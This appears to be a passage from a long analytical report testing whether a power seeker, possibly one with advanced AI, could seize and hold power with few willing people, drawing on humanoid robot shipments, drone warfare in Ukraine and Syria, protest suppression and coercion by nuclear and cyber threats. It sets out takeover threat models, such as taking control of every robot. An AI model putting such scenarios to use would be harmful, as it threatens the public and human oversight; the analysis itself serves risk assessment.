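In February 2026 Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots to Ukraine, where they mainly moved supplies in dangerous areas. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report, says that the robot carries only about 20 kilograms, is not waterproof and has too little battery life for large-scale use. Each robot costs about $150,000. Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, based on a BBC visit to the company, adds that the robot could not get up after a fall and that its hands were too weak for demanding work. It also says that the robot had no battery, which contradicts the other accounts unless the BBC saw a version that ran on a cable.

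The favorable assessments of the tests come from the robots' maker, Foundation. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the tests had demonstrated the robots' potential, and RBC-Ukraine reported that the company's management considered the first results a success. Ukraine's defense ministry declined to comment and the Pentagon did not reply to journalists, according to The Public's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line*. Without published figures for missions, falls or breakdowns, outsiders cannot tell how reliable the robots were.

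Promises about the next model also deserve some caution. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* gave its expected payload as 80 kilograms, but Pathak has since promised only about 40, twice the MK-1's, along with "superhuman" abilities. He hopes to have robots in the American military within 12 to 18 months, and the company holds $24 million in government research contracts. Ukrainian units already use wheeled and tracked ground vehicles that carry hundreds of kilograms, so even a much better Phantom would need to be useful for something other than carrying loads.

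### How many humanoids there are

Estimates of how many humanoid robots manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026 range from about 19,000, by Smart Analytics Global (TechNode, 2026), to more than 40,000. Counterpoint Research (2026) and the market research firm IDC (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026) also made estimates. Two Chinese industry bodies reported much higher numbers than these firms, though they counted only Chinese makers. ChinaTechNews (2026) gives the lower number, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the higher.

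| Who counted | Total | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | about 8,400 | about 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | – |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) | – | – |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 (Chinese makers only) | – | – |

The three market research firms roughly agree about AgiBot, the largest maker, so most of the disagreement must be about other makers. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 16,700 robots, and all other makers in the world shipped about 5,300. For the Committee of 100 to be right as well, Chinese firms other than AgiBot and Unitree would have had to ship more than 23,000.

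The most likely explanation is that the trackers define "humanoid" differently, though their published summaries do not give their counting rules. Many of these machines are small. CGTN (2026) reported that only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids IDC credited to AgiBot in 2025 were full-size. Several makers also sell robots with two arms and a wheeled base, which some trackers may count and others leave out. Makers' own figures can differ too. The consultancy Omdia counted 4,200 Unitree humanoids for 2025, according to CGTN (2026), while Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500.

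Counterpoint estimates that more than 60 percent of the robots went into entertainment, research and the production of training data, and 13 percent into manufacturing. Smart Analytics Global puts over 70 percent in industrial and commercial uses, perhaps because it counts robots rented out to dance as commercial. Very few do police work. SUPCON says it has nearly 50 traffic robots in about eight cities and expects to have close to 200 by the end of the year. A power seeker who took control of every humanoid in the world would therefore have mostly small entertainment robots and laboratory machines.

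### Bodies or minds

Roboticists disagree about whether better software could turn such machines into workers or police. If software is the main limit, a lab with far better AI could improve every existing robot with a single update, and premise 3, on how long machines take to build, would be much weaker. If hardware is the main limit, the lab would have to design, test and manufacture new robots.

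Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, is the best-known pessimist about humanoid robots. In September 2025 he wrote that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away, and he advised people to keep three meters from any full-size walking robot, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. He argues that companies train robots on video, which records what hands do but not what they feel. Lee also expects robots to develop slowly, and an article by another writer in his newsletter, Understanding AI, gives the reasons in detail. It describes overheating and falls as "tricky engineering challenges that don't necessarily benefit from quicker AI progress". It compares robotics now with self-driving cars in 2015, when companies promised full self-driving within about five years. A decade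 later Waymo runs robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

Robots can now do some chores that Brooks's side expected them to fail at, but slowly and unreliably. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 chores for robots, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, some of which he thought would need a sense of touch. Within four months Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do. But the robots succeeded only 52 percent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every chore. Holson set harder chores in January 2026, and seven months later Understanding AI reported no known solution to any of them.

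Robots are learning new tasks faster, however. In August 2026 the startup Generalist announced a model that picks up a new task from one human demonstration, and soon afterward Skild AI announced one that needs a single video. Anthropic has found that newer general-purpose models are better at supervising the programs that control robot arms, for instance at recognizing when a movement is about to fail. Supervision still makes results somewhat worse overall, but the strongest models help on tasks that the control program cannot do alone. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a few years away. Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis* suggested that robots might handle objects at human speed with 90 percent reliability by the end of 2026, which looks too hopeful given the results so far.

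Remote control helps show whether a robot's software or its body limits what it can do, because a human operator does the thinking. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, almost certainly with people steering them. Their bodies were good enough for bar work, so they lacked the software to do it alone. But when researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system that lets a humanoid copy an operator's whole-body movements, the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, especially when the robot crouched. This suggests that software is the main limit on light work with the hands, such as searching for papers, and bodies are the main limit on work that takes strength and endurance, such as dragging somebody out of a building.

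Robot bodies are also improving quickly. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds. The fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20. Better AI may well speed up the design of motors and hands, but some faults appear only with use. Agility found that thousands of steps bent a circuit board in its robots' legs until crouching disconnected a cable and the robot fell over. On this evidence, a sudden leap in AI would probably make existing robots much better at searching, but not much better at physically subduing people.

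### Whether the machines need to look like people

Most of the work of repression may not require humanoid robots. Rivière and Denain observe that the human form is rarely the best one in industry, and that moving robots specialize by terrain, with wheels for flat surfaces, four legs for rough ground and drones for the air. Humanoids have the advantage in spaces built for people. Singapore's developers chose the humanoid shape so that robots could use officers' existing tools and buildings. The same advantage applies in homes, where fugitives and rifles are most likely to be. In June 2025, police in Chengdu, in southwestern China, put four-legged, wheeled and humanoid robots on patrol alongside human officers, according to Newsgd (2026).

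A power seeker in late 2026 could therefore use drones and cameras for surveillance and wheeled machines to guard gates, but would still need people to search homes and arrest those who resist. This weakens premise 2 without refuting it, because machines would reduce the number of willing people needed, but not to zero. If, for illustration, searches and arrests took a quarter of a force's working hours and machines did the rest, an occupation that needed 800,000 people would need 200,000. Those people would be breaking down doors and taking neighbors away, the orders people are most likely to refuse.

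A ruler willing to have people killed rather than arrested has an easier technical problem, because a robot needs neither hands nor balance to kill. Small drones already do it cheaply.

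## What cheap attack drones can and cannot force people to do

The war in Ukraine is the best test of the objection that cheap drones let a power seeker do without heavy industry and large numbers of soldiers. It supports the claim about industry, which counts against premise 3. It gives much less support to the claim about soldiers, which concerns premises 1 and 2, because drones there have killed or maimed hundreds of thousands of soldiers without bringing much territory under anyone's control.

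### What they are and what they cost

An FPV drone is usually a quadcopter with a camera and a small explosive charge. The pilot watches the camera's picture through goggles and steers the drone into its target. A one-way attack drone flies much farther, often hundreds of kilometers, to a location programmed in advance. The best known is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now produces domestically.

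An FPV drone costs around $500 and a Shahed $20,000 to $50,000, according to public estimates. Stanford's Hoover Institution reports that a typical Ukrainian ground robot costs about $24,000 and that a brigade could buy 77 of them for the price of one armored infantry vehicle, which implies that the vehicle costs about $1.85 million. All prices below are approximate.

| Drone | What it is up against | Drone's price as a share of the other's |
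|---|---|---|
| FPV, $500 | Armored infantry vehicle, $1.85 million | 0.03 percent |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Patriot missile fired at it, $4 million | 0.9 percent |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Interceptor drone sent after it, $2,500 | 1,400 percent |

Comparing the price of one FPV with that of the vehicle makes FPVs look better than they are, because most of them fail. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPVs did not reach their targets. Watling's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) reports that armor with extra protection can also survive 10 to 15 hits with repairable damage. But even if four in five drones fail and a vehicle takes 20 hits to destroy, the attacker needs 100 drones, which cost $50,000, or less than 3 percent of the price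 of the vehicle.

Cheap interceptor drones have helped defenders, and Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered attack drones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters in December that Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of the jet-powered drones, but he called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, five times as many as the year before, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026). If a fifth of that many got through, there would be 11,000 explosions a year.

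### How many people they kill

Ukraine's defense ministry says Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026. Rushton (2026) reports in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* that officials verify each strike from video, and that verified hits earn units points they can exchange for more equipment. Drones accounted for 32,739, or about 70 percent, of the 46,230 Russian casualties that Ukraine counted in September.

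Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers 'record' soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production* reported that the Ukrainian figure was 96 percent in March. Drones are unlikely to have lost so much importance in six months. The defense minister said that the March losses were all confirmed on video, and drones film their own attacks, unlike mines and mortar shells, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. It also fits the estimate of a Latvian intelligence service, reported in AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026), that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of casualties on both sides.

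These deaths cost little by military standards, but more than the price of one drone suggests. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of Ukraine's parliament, estimates in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* that the country will make eight or nine million FPVs this year. Ten months' production would be about seven million, or some 23 drones, costing nearly $12,000, for each Russian casualty. This figure is crude because units keep some drones in stock and use many against vehicles, and because other types of drone caused some of the casualties.

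Firsov also writes that Russian infantry attacked in groups of 30 to 50 early in the war and now attack in groups of two to four. *No tanks, lone soldiers* (Terajima, 2026) reports, citing a Ukrainian military spokesman, that some attack alone. Those who get through hide until others join them. Tanks have almost disappeared from assaults. Ukrainian reconnaissance spotted 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023, but Watling found that it spotted only 23 along the whole front in the first 24 days of August 2025.

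Soldiers attacking on foot also suffer heavy losses. Ukrainian drone operators say Russian units trying to slip through lose 14 of every 15 soldiers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*. Operators have reasons to exaggerate, but the slower Russian advance suggests the losses are very high.

### Jamming, nets, fog and autonomy

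Watling lists several weaknesses of FPVs that matter a good deal to anyone hoping to rule with them. Soldiers can easily protect fixed positions from FPVs, jammers can block the radio link that most of them depend on, and bad weather grounds them. They also carry too little explosive for many targets. Both armies have hung nets over supply roads and around guns, and both fly some FPVs on a long fiber-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Weather also affects the daily counts of soldiers hit. When Russia attacked under fog on November 13, Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 soldiers, down from 688 the day before, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*.

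Software could in principle remove the need for a radio link and a pilot. Long-range drones already navigate to fixed points on their own. The most common autonomy software for FPVs keeps the drone on course to a target the pilot has selected, even if the video feed cuts out. Ukrainian pilots whom Watling interviewed in August 2025 were unimpressed. One commander said that except against certain targets it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness". It worked better on things with a regular outline, such as radar antennas. AI has improved greatly since then, so this assessment may be out of date, although an expendable drone has room for only a small, cheap computer.

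Swarms, in which several drones coordinate with one another, have reached the battlefield on a small scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. Soldiers still chose the target, but the software determined which drones would strike and when, so fewer pilots were needed.

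An FPV pilot matters for premise 2 because the pilot might refuse an order to attack a neighbor, just as a soldier might. A swarm that chose its own victims would need far fewer people. It would also misidentify some targets, which would matter less to a power seeker trying to frighten a crowd than to one trying to kill ten particular organizers.

### Rebels and criminals with drones

Some groups have used attack drones effectively without an arms industry behind them. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that ruled Idlib in northwestern Syria, had a drone unit when it attacked government forces in late November 2024. Its drones hit vehicles and officers behind the front, which HTS would previously have needed an air force to do. Aleppo fell within days and Damascus on December 8.

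Drones were only part of the reason the Syrian government fell. Many of its soldiers were badly paid and left without fighting, while Russia and Hezbollah, which had rescued the government before, were busy with their own wars. The rebel group HTS then had to hold the country. It had perhaps 30,000 fighters for more than 20 million people, or fewer than 1.5 per 1,000, so it brought police from Idlib to Damascus and began recruiting. In March 2025, gunmen loyal to the old government attacked the new security forces on the coast. The new government sent in more fighters, some of whom massacred civilians from the Alawite minority. United Nations investigators estimated that about 1,400 people were killed. HTS had too few disciplined people to put down the revolt without a massacre, and drones did not make up for the shortage.

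Latin American criminal groups have also adopted drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in six months of 2023. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that people linked to cartels joined the country's foreign legion to learn to fly FPVs, though the rise in attacks began earlier. The paper concludes that human skill, rather than AI, has spread from war zones so far. In Colombia, officials blamed a drone for the loss of a police helicopter in August 2025 during an operation to destroy coca crops. At least 12 officers died.

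Such attacks keep the police away and drive out rivals and villagers. Drones have made the attackers' local power harder for a state to break, which is a real gain for a private power seeker. But these groups still rule their territory mainly through people, who collect the protection money, watch the road and find out which shopkeepers have been talking to the army.

A power seeker can also use drones to assassinate people, and killing a particular general is easier than making the general's army obey. Even so, small-drone attacks on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, in 2021 both failed.

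### Ground that neither army holds

Drones have made a strip along the Ukrainian front unsafe for everyone. *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, calls this strip the kill zone and puts its depth at 15 to 25 kilometers from the front line. Both armies can make the area deadly, but neither can use it normally or gather infantry or heavy equipment in large numbers near the front line.

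Armies distinguish between denying ground and holding it. An army denies ground when it can stop the enemy from using it, and holds ground when its own people can use it to deliver supplies, evacuate the wounded and eventually reopen schools. Drones are very good at denying ground. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*, Russian drones were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one highway near the city of Pokrovsk in July 2025, so soldiers had to carry supplies on foot. The strikes did not let Russia use the highway itself.

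Édouard Maurin, who commanded a volunteer platoon in the same region, gives a small example of what it takes to hold a position in *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (2026). He writes that his platoon had to hold a large open trench in January 2025. The first eight men were out of action within a day, and the next four lasted less than ten minutes. A few hundred meters away, six riflemen hidden in two holes under the trees held out for ten days against the same assault. Drones brought them water and ammunition and harassed the attackers, but the position stayed Ukrainian because the six men were in it.

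Most analysts of the war agree that holding ground takes infantry. Watling writes that "the infantry hold ground", and *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says drones cannot replace a soldier in this role. Another think tank, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), adds that Ukraine often lacks the troops to clear and hold an area after drones have attacked it. Some brigades keep infantry at the front for at least three months without relief because the journey out is so dangerous, the military analyst Rob Lee says in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*.

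Advances therefore remain short and slow. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) describes Operation Vivaldi, one of Ukraine's most successful recent offensives. Preparations began in May, and Ukrainian forces spent months cutting off supplies to Russian drone crews and other support units. Small assault groups advanced 10 to 15 kilometers in the autumn.

The Hoover Institution, by contrast, argues that Ukrainian ground robots are increasingly taking and holding ground themselves. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports more than four times as many missions in October as in January, though the count includes supply runs and evacuations. One Ukrainian brigade has said that a robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days, with soldiers servicing it every two days. If such cases become common,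 armies will need fewer infantry to hold a front. But a gun that shoots whatever approaches is enough to hold a tree line because few residents remain near the front. It would be useless for running a town, where most of the people approaching it would be civilians on everyday errands.

So far, killing on this scale has not made the Russian government give in. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them* reports that Ukraine's top drone commander, Robert Brovdi, told The Economist that drones took out more Russian soldiers in December 2025 than Moscow recruited. Yet Russia kept attacking. Rushton's (2026) *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* reports that, by Ukraine's count, Russia lost more men in October 2026 than in any earlier month, and 2,980 on November 8 alone, while its diplomats were negotiating. A government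 may value its soldiers' lives less than its own survival, so threatening the rulers themselves might work better.

### Kherson with soldiers and without them

The southern Ukrainian city of Kherson is close to a natural experiment, because Russia has both occupied it and attacked it with drones. Russian troops captured the city in March 2022. Residents marched against them for weeks, and the soldiers broke up the marches with tear gas and gunfire. They also took away officials and activists. The occupiers then introduced the ruble, handed out Russian passports and staged a vote on annexation. Few people believed the result, and partisans killed several collaborators. But the Russians could make people line up, sign papers and accept a currency they did not want.

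Since Russian forces retreated across the Dnipro River in November 2022, their drone pilots on the opposite bank have hunted pedestrians, cyclists, buses and ambulances. Residents call this the "human safari". FPV pilots can see exactly what they are about to hit, as the Institute for the Study of War points out, so their accuracy should have spared civilians. A United Nations commission concluded in 2025 that the attacks along this stretch of the river were crimes against humanity, intended to drive people out of their homes.

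In that respect the drones have worked. Most of the prewar population of about 280,000 has left, and nets now cover many streets. But the people who stayed still use Ukrainian money, call Ukrainian police and answer to Ukrainian officials. Russia had more control over Kherson in the eight months its soldiers occupied the city than in the four years it has been able to kill residents from across the river.

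Kherson is an imperfect test because Ukrainian troops defend the city and jam many of the drones. People under a ruler who had already won would have no army to protect them and might have nowhere to flee. Russia also has not offered the residents a bargain, such as safety in return for raising its flag. Kherson does show that drones alone can make people leave or hide, but not that they can make people do something useful outdoors.

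### Drones over a protest

A ruler who already runs the country might only want to stop opponents from gathering, and drones look far more useful for that than for forcing people to do things. Surveillance software could pick out the organizers, and drones could watch the streets day and night and attack any crowd that formed. The East German authorities held back in 1989, but drones with few or no pilots would remove most of the people who might do so.

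Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI surveillance might make possible an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and they list next-generation drones among weapons that could give one state sweeping advantages over others. They do not work out how the two would combine inside a country, but drones could plausibly deter protest. Trained soldiers with jammers now cross open ground alone and at a run to avoid drones, so unarmed marchers would probably stay at home.

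In the nearest real case, which was much milder, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones in February 2024 on farmers marching toward Delhi. Some farmers flew kites to tangle the drones. The gas, concrete barricades and a large police force kept the march out of the capital, but the farmers camped at the state border for 13 months, until police in neighboring Punjab detained their leaders and cleared the site with bulldozers. Drones that killed would have frightened people far more, so the case is weak evidence of what a ruler prepared to massacre people could achieve. It does show that keeping a crowd out of a place is easier than making it go home.

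Massacres have worked for rulers who also had plenty of people on the ground. After the shooting in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese government kept the city under martial law for seven months. It still controlled jobs and housing, and it had its police and party members in every workplace. Those people found the organizers who had gone into hiding. A drone can follow someone indoors. *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (The Star, February 2026) describes one that chased a Ukrainian soldier into a building and shattered his knee. But a drone cannot question the neighbors, and nobody can question a suspect it has killed.

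A ruler's opponents can also get cheap drones. In Myanmar, groups that took up arms after the 2021 coup used modified civilian drones to help overrun many army posts, until the junta acquired more drones and jammers of its own. A ruler's informers, officials and engineers have to travel to work, and in a country full of $500 weapons they could be as exposed as the protesters. Jamming, better intelligence and control over imported parts would all favor the ruler, but a private group that has just seized power might have none of these, so cheap drones could raise the number of guards it needs.

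The reply from drones and surveillance is therefore strongest for a ruler who has inherited a working state and wants only to keep people off the streets. In that case, a few thousand operators might do what used to take a hundred thousand riot police, and premise 1 would overstate the numbers needed. The reply is weakest where the ruler needs people's labor, because keeping people off the streets does not make them work, and a general strike empties the streets too. Ukrainian drones and missiles drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the port of Sevastopol, but they did not give Ukraine control of the port. A drone over a harbor can stop every ship from unloading, but if the dockers stay at home, it can only threaten to kill them.

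## Ruling by threat instead of occupation

Dockers who think a drone will kill them if they stay at home may go to work. If a whole country obeyed out of fear, premise 1 would be wrong. Instead of frightening workers one at a time, a power seeker could threaten the government with severe harm and leave ministers to run the docks. Threats sometimes make governments comply, but they fail more often than they succeed, and a demand to give up power is about the largest anyone can make.

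### What a threat needs

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to keep someone from acting, from what he called compellence, which uses a threat to make someone act. He illustrated the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road can wait, because the other driver then decides whether they collide. A driver who wants to clear someone else's car off the road has to drive at it so fast that only the other person can prevent the crash.

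Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. It needs a deadline, or the target can put off complying forever. The threatener often has to start the punishment and be able to sustain it until the target gives in. The demand is also harder to define. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far.

Schelling's account implies that a compellent threat needs four things:

- a demand clear enough that the target knows when it has complied;
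- the means to do the harm;
- credibility, so that the target believes the threatener would really do it;
- assurance that the harm will not follow if the target complies.

Assurance is the easiest of these to forget. Suppose a threat, if carried out, would kill *H* people. Let *p* be the chance that the threatener carries it out after a refusal, *q* the chance that it does so even after the target complies, and *C* the cost of complying, measured in the same units. Complying makes sense only if

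(*p* − *q*)*H* > *C*

If a threatened attack would kill a million people (*H*) and has a 50 percent chance of happening when the target refuses (*p*), complying saves 500,000 lives on average, provided the threatener never attacks a target that complies. If the chance of attack after complying (*q*) is 40 percent, complying saves 100,000.

Whatever makes a threatener more frightening tends to raise both the chance that it will punish a target for refusing and the chance that it will punish a target that complies. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the "assurance dilemma" and traces it through efforts to stop the nuclear programs of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* reports a survey experiment that presented a representative sample of Americans with a hypothetical dispute with China. The results supported the idea that greater power makes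 threats more believable and promises of restraint less so. Members of the public answering a survey may not respond as a cabinet would in a crisis, but the underlying argument is strong.

Reassuring others is especially hard for a power seeker whose AI is improving quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States might reassure other countries if it gained an overwhelming lead in AI. A country may not keep today's promises once it is far stronger, and its leaders or their intentions may have changed by then. A private group with no record of keeping promises would find it even harder to reassure others.

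### What bombing has achieved

*Hammer and Anvil* (2022) summarizes the political scientist Robert Pape's study of all 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. For each, he asked whether military pressure made the target accept the attacker's political demands, and how much of that pressure came from the air rather than from armies and navies. He distinguished three strategies: punishment (hurting civilians or the economy), killing leaders, and denial (convincing the enemy that its military strategy will fail). Punishment rarely if ever worked, and neither did killing leaders without other pressure. Denial worked best, but successful coercion usually took nearly as long, and cost nearly as much, as fighting to a finish.

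Pape's clearest comparison is between two periods of American bombing in Vietnam. Bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to stop North Vietnam from supporting the insurgency in the South. Bombing in 1972 killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, yet it helped persuade the North to negotiate. Pape attributes the difference to the North's switch from guerrilla war to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and South Vietnamese troops together could stop. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), the North also ended up coercing the United States, by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept.

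Critics have called Pape's categories too mechanistic, according to War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs. His cases also probably make threats look weaker than they are, because a government that gives in at once is never bombed, so his list leaves out the threats that worked best.

### Iran in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran that came close to testing Pape's findings. On the first day they killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other top officials. In five weeks they destroyed Iran's air force and almost all of its navy, according to NPR's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*. President Trump had told Iranians, "When we are finished, take over your government," which the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, quotes in its account of his war aims.

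They did not take it over. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and six months later The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the population had not risen and the leadership had not split. According to Fortune (2026), American intelligence analysts had concluded shortly before the war that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring in a new government, even if the attackers killed the existing leaders.

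The campaign against Iran had ample means, but its demands were much less clear and its assurances were weaker still. Trump later said that regime change "was not our goal", SBS reported, which probably made it harder for Iranian officials to work out what would satisfy him. Iran's foreign minister said in December that the Americans had betrayed every negotiation midway, sometimes by starting a war, and that "there is no trust", according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran could also hurt its attackers by closing most of the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers. On December 4 its top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, as CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported, despite an American blockade and inflation that had passed 80 percent in the summer.

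Iranians who hated the government still had to live among its police, and the Americans had no police there. At the start of the year the Iranian authorities had crushed mass protests, killing more than 7,000 people by one rights group's estimate that NPR cites. They then executed at least 56 people on security charges between mid-March and late August. This is a simpler explanation than the one some observers give, that the bombing rallied even the government's opponents. Journal21's *Das iranische Regime hat überlebt, doch wie viel Rückhalt hat es?* (2026) weighs that view against what is known of public opinion.

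The Iran war does not settle whether ruling by threat would work for a power seeker willing to kill millions. The World Health Organization counted 3,375 Iranian dead, far fewer than a nuclear weapon or an engineered virus could kill. The pressure also achieved something, since Iran signed a memorandum in June on ending the war, though the talks have since stalled.

### What nuclear weapons have achieved

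Nuclear weapons are the best available guide to threats of mass death. *Standoffs* (2017), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, uses a set of 210 compellent threats that states made against one another between 1918 and 2001. Some threats came from several states at once, so the set contains 242 pairs of threatener and target. The book counts a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatener did not have to use force.

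Threats by states without nuclear weapons succeeded 32 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for states with them. The rate was 16 percent when only the threatener had nuclear weapons. After Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear states was no longer statistically significant, so the safest reading is that nuclear weapons did not help. Several of the failed threats involved modest demands. In 1979 the United States could not make Iran release the hostages in its embassy, and in the 1980s South Africa, which was secretly building nuclear weapons, could not make its much weaker neighbors stop supporting the African National Congress.

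Success rates can mislead, however. The political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that strong states may ask for more. If a strong state gets 90 percent of what is in dispute half the time, and a weak one gets 30 percent half the time, they have the same success rate, but the strong state gains three times as much.

Most of these crises also had no nuclear element except that one side owned the bomb. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) counted only demands backed by an open or implied threat to use it. They found ten since 1945. Three plausibly worked: against Japan in 1945, in the Cuban crisis of 1962, and in the Soviet Union's border conflict with China in 1969. Their explanation of the Japanese case matters most for AI. A government that knows its opponent's strength can avoid a quarrel it expects to lose, so the quarrels that become crises tend to be evenly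 matched. Japan did not know about the bomb when it chose to fight. A power seeker with a secret weapon would have the same advantage.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but the monopoly alone did not let it control other countries. Historians still argue over how much the bombs, rather than the Soviet declaration of war, contributed to Japan's surrender, and American troops then occupied the country anyway. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. American leaders were unwilling to threaten nuclear war over either, though a more ruthless government might have gained more from its position.

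Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons for the weak record of nuclear threats. The weapons cannot seize what is in dispute, using them would bring sanctions and new enemies, and the threatener's own survival is seldom at stake. Only the first reason clearly applies to a power seeker. Somebody halfway through a coup who expects to die in prison if it fails does have their survival at stake, and may not worry much about sanctions.

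### Threats by computer

Cyberattacks seem like the natural weapon for a group whose strength is software, but they have rarely forced concessions. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, 2018) examined about 190 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Roughly one in twenty produced a concession, and usually the attacker was also using military threats, sanctions or diplomacy. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2019) compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine and found that the cyberattacks had no noticeable effect on how the other side fought.

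Cyber threats are hard to sustain, largely because attackers have to show what they can do to be believed, and the demonstration tells engineers what to repair. Better AI might ease this, because attackers who find new flaws faster than engineers fix the old ones could reveal a few and still have others to use. But defenders have AI too, and repairs made after a successful attack would leave fewer flaws for the next one to exploit. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, but nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible.

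Criminals often use hacking to coerce people. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers about $4.4 million after they locked its business computers. Ransomware gangs demand something small and clearly defined, can show that they have done the damage, and usually undo it after payment, because victims would soon stop paying a gang that cheated them. Victims have less reason to pay when they can't trust that payment will end the threat. In 2024 the owner of Change Healthcare, which processes American medical bills, paid $22 million, and a second gang then demanded money over the same stolen data. This kind of coercion differs from governing because a company that will pay once to get its files back would resist an open-ended demand to obey the hackers.

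### A group threatens a whole country

Suppose a private group in a country of 50 million can shut down the electricity grid for months, and threatens to do so unless the government hands over political power.

1. **Demand.** Ministers could resign in an afternoon, but resignation is only the start. The group then needs police, judges and tax officials to take its orders, and each order is a new demand.
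2. **Means.** The government will want proof. Blacking out one city would supply it, and would also start a manhunt and a rush to protect the rest of the grid.
3. **Credibility.** Wrecking the whole country would leave the group with little to rule and nothing left to threaten. Schelling describes a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is, and the captive keeps quiet because a dead man can't tell him. Blackouts that spread one city at a time are more believable, but they give the police time.
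4. **Assurance.** After winning, the group cannot give up its weapon, because it has no other hold on the country. People would be in as much danger after surrendering as before.
5. **Afterwards.** Say the government gives in anyway, and a mayor ignores a new tax. The group can black out the mayor's town, which punishes 100,000 people for the disobedience of one, or it can send somebody to arrest the mayor. For the second it needs police.

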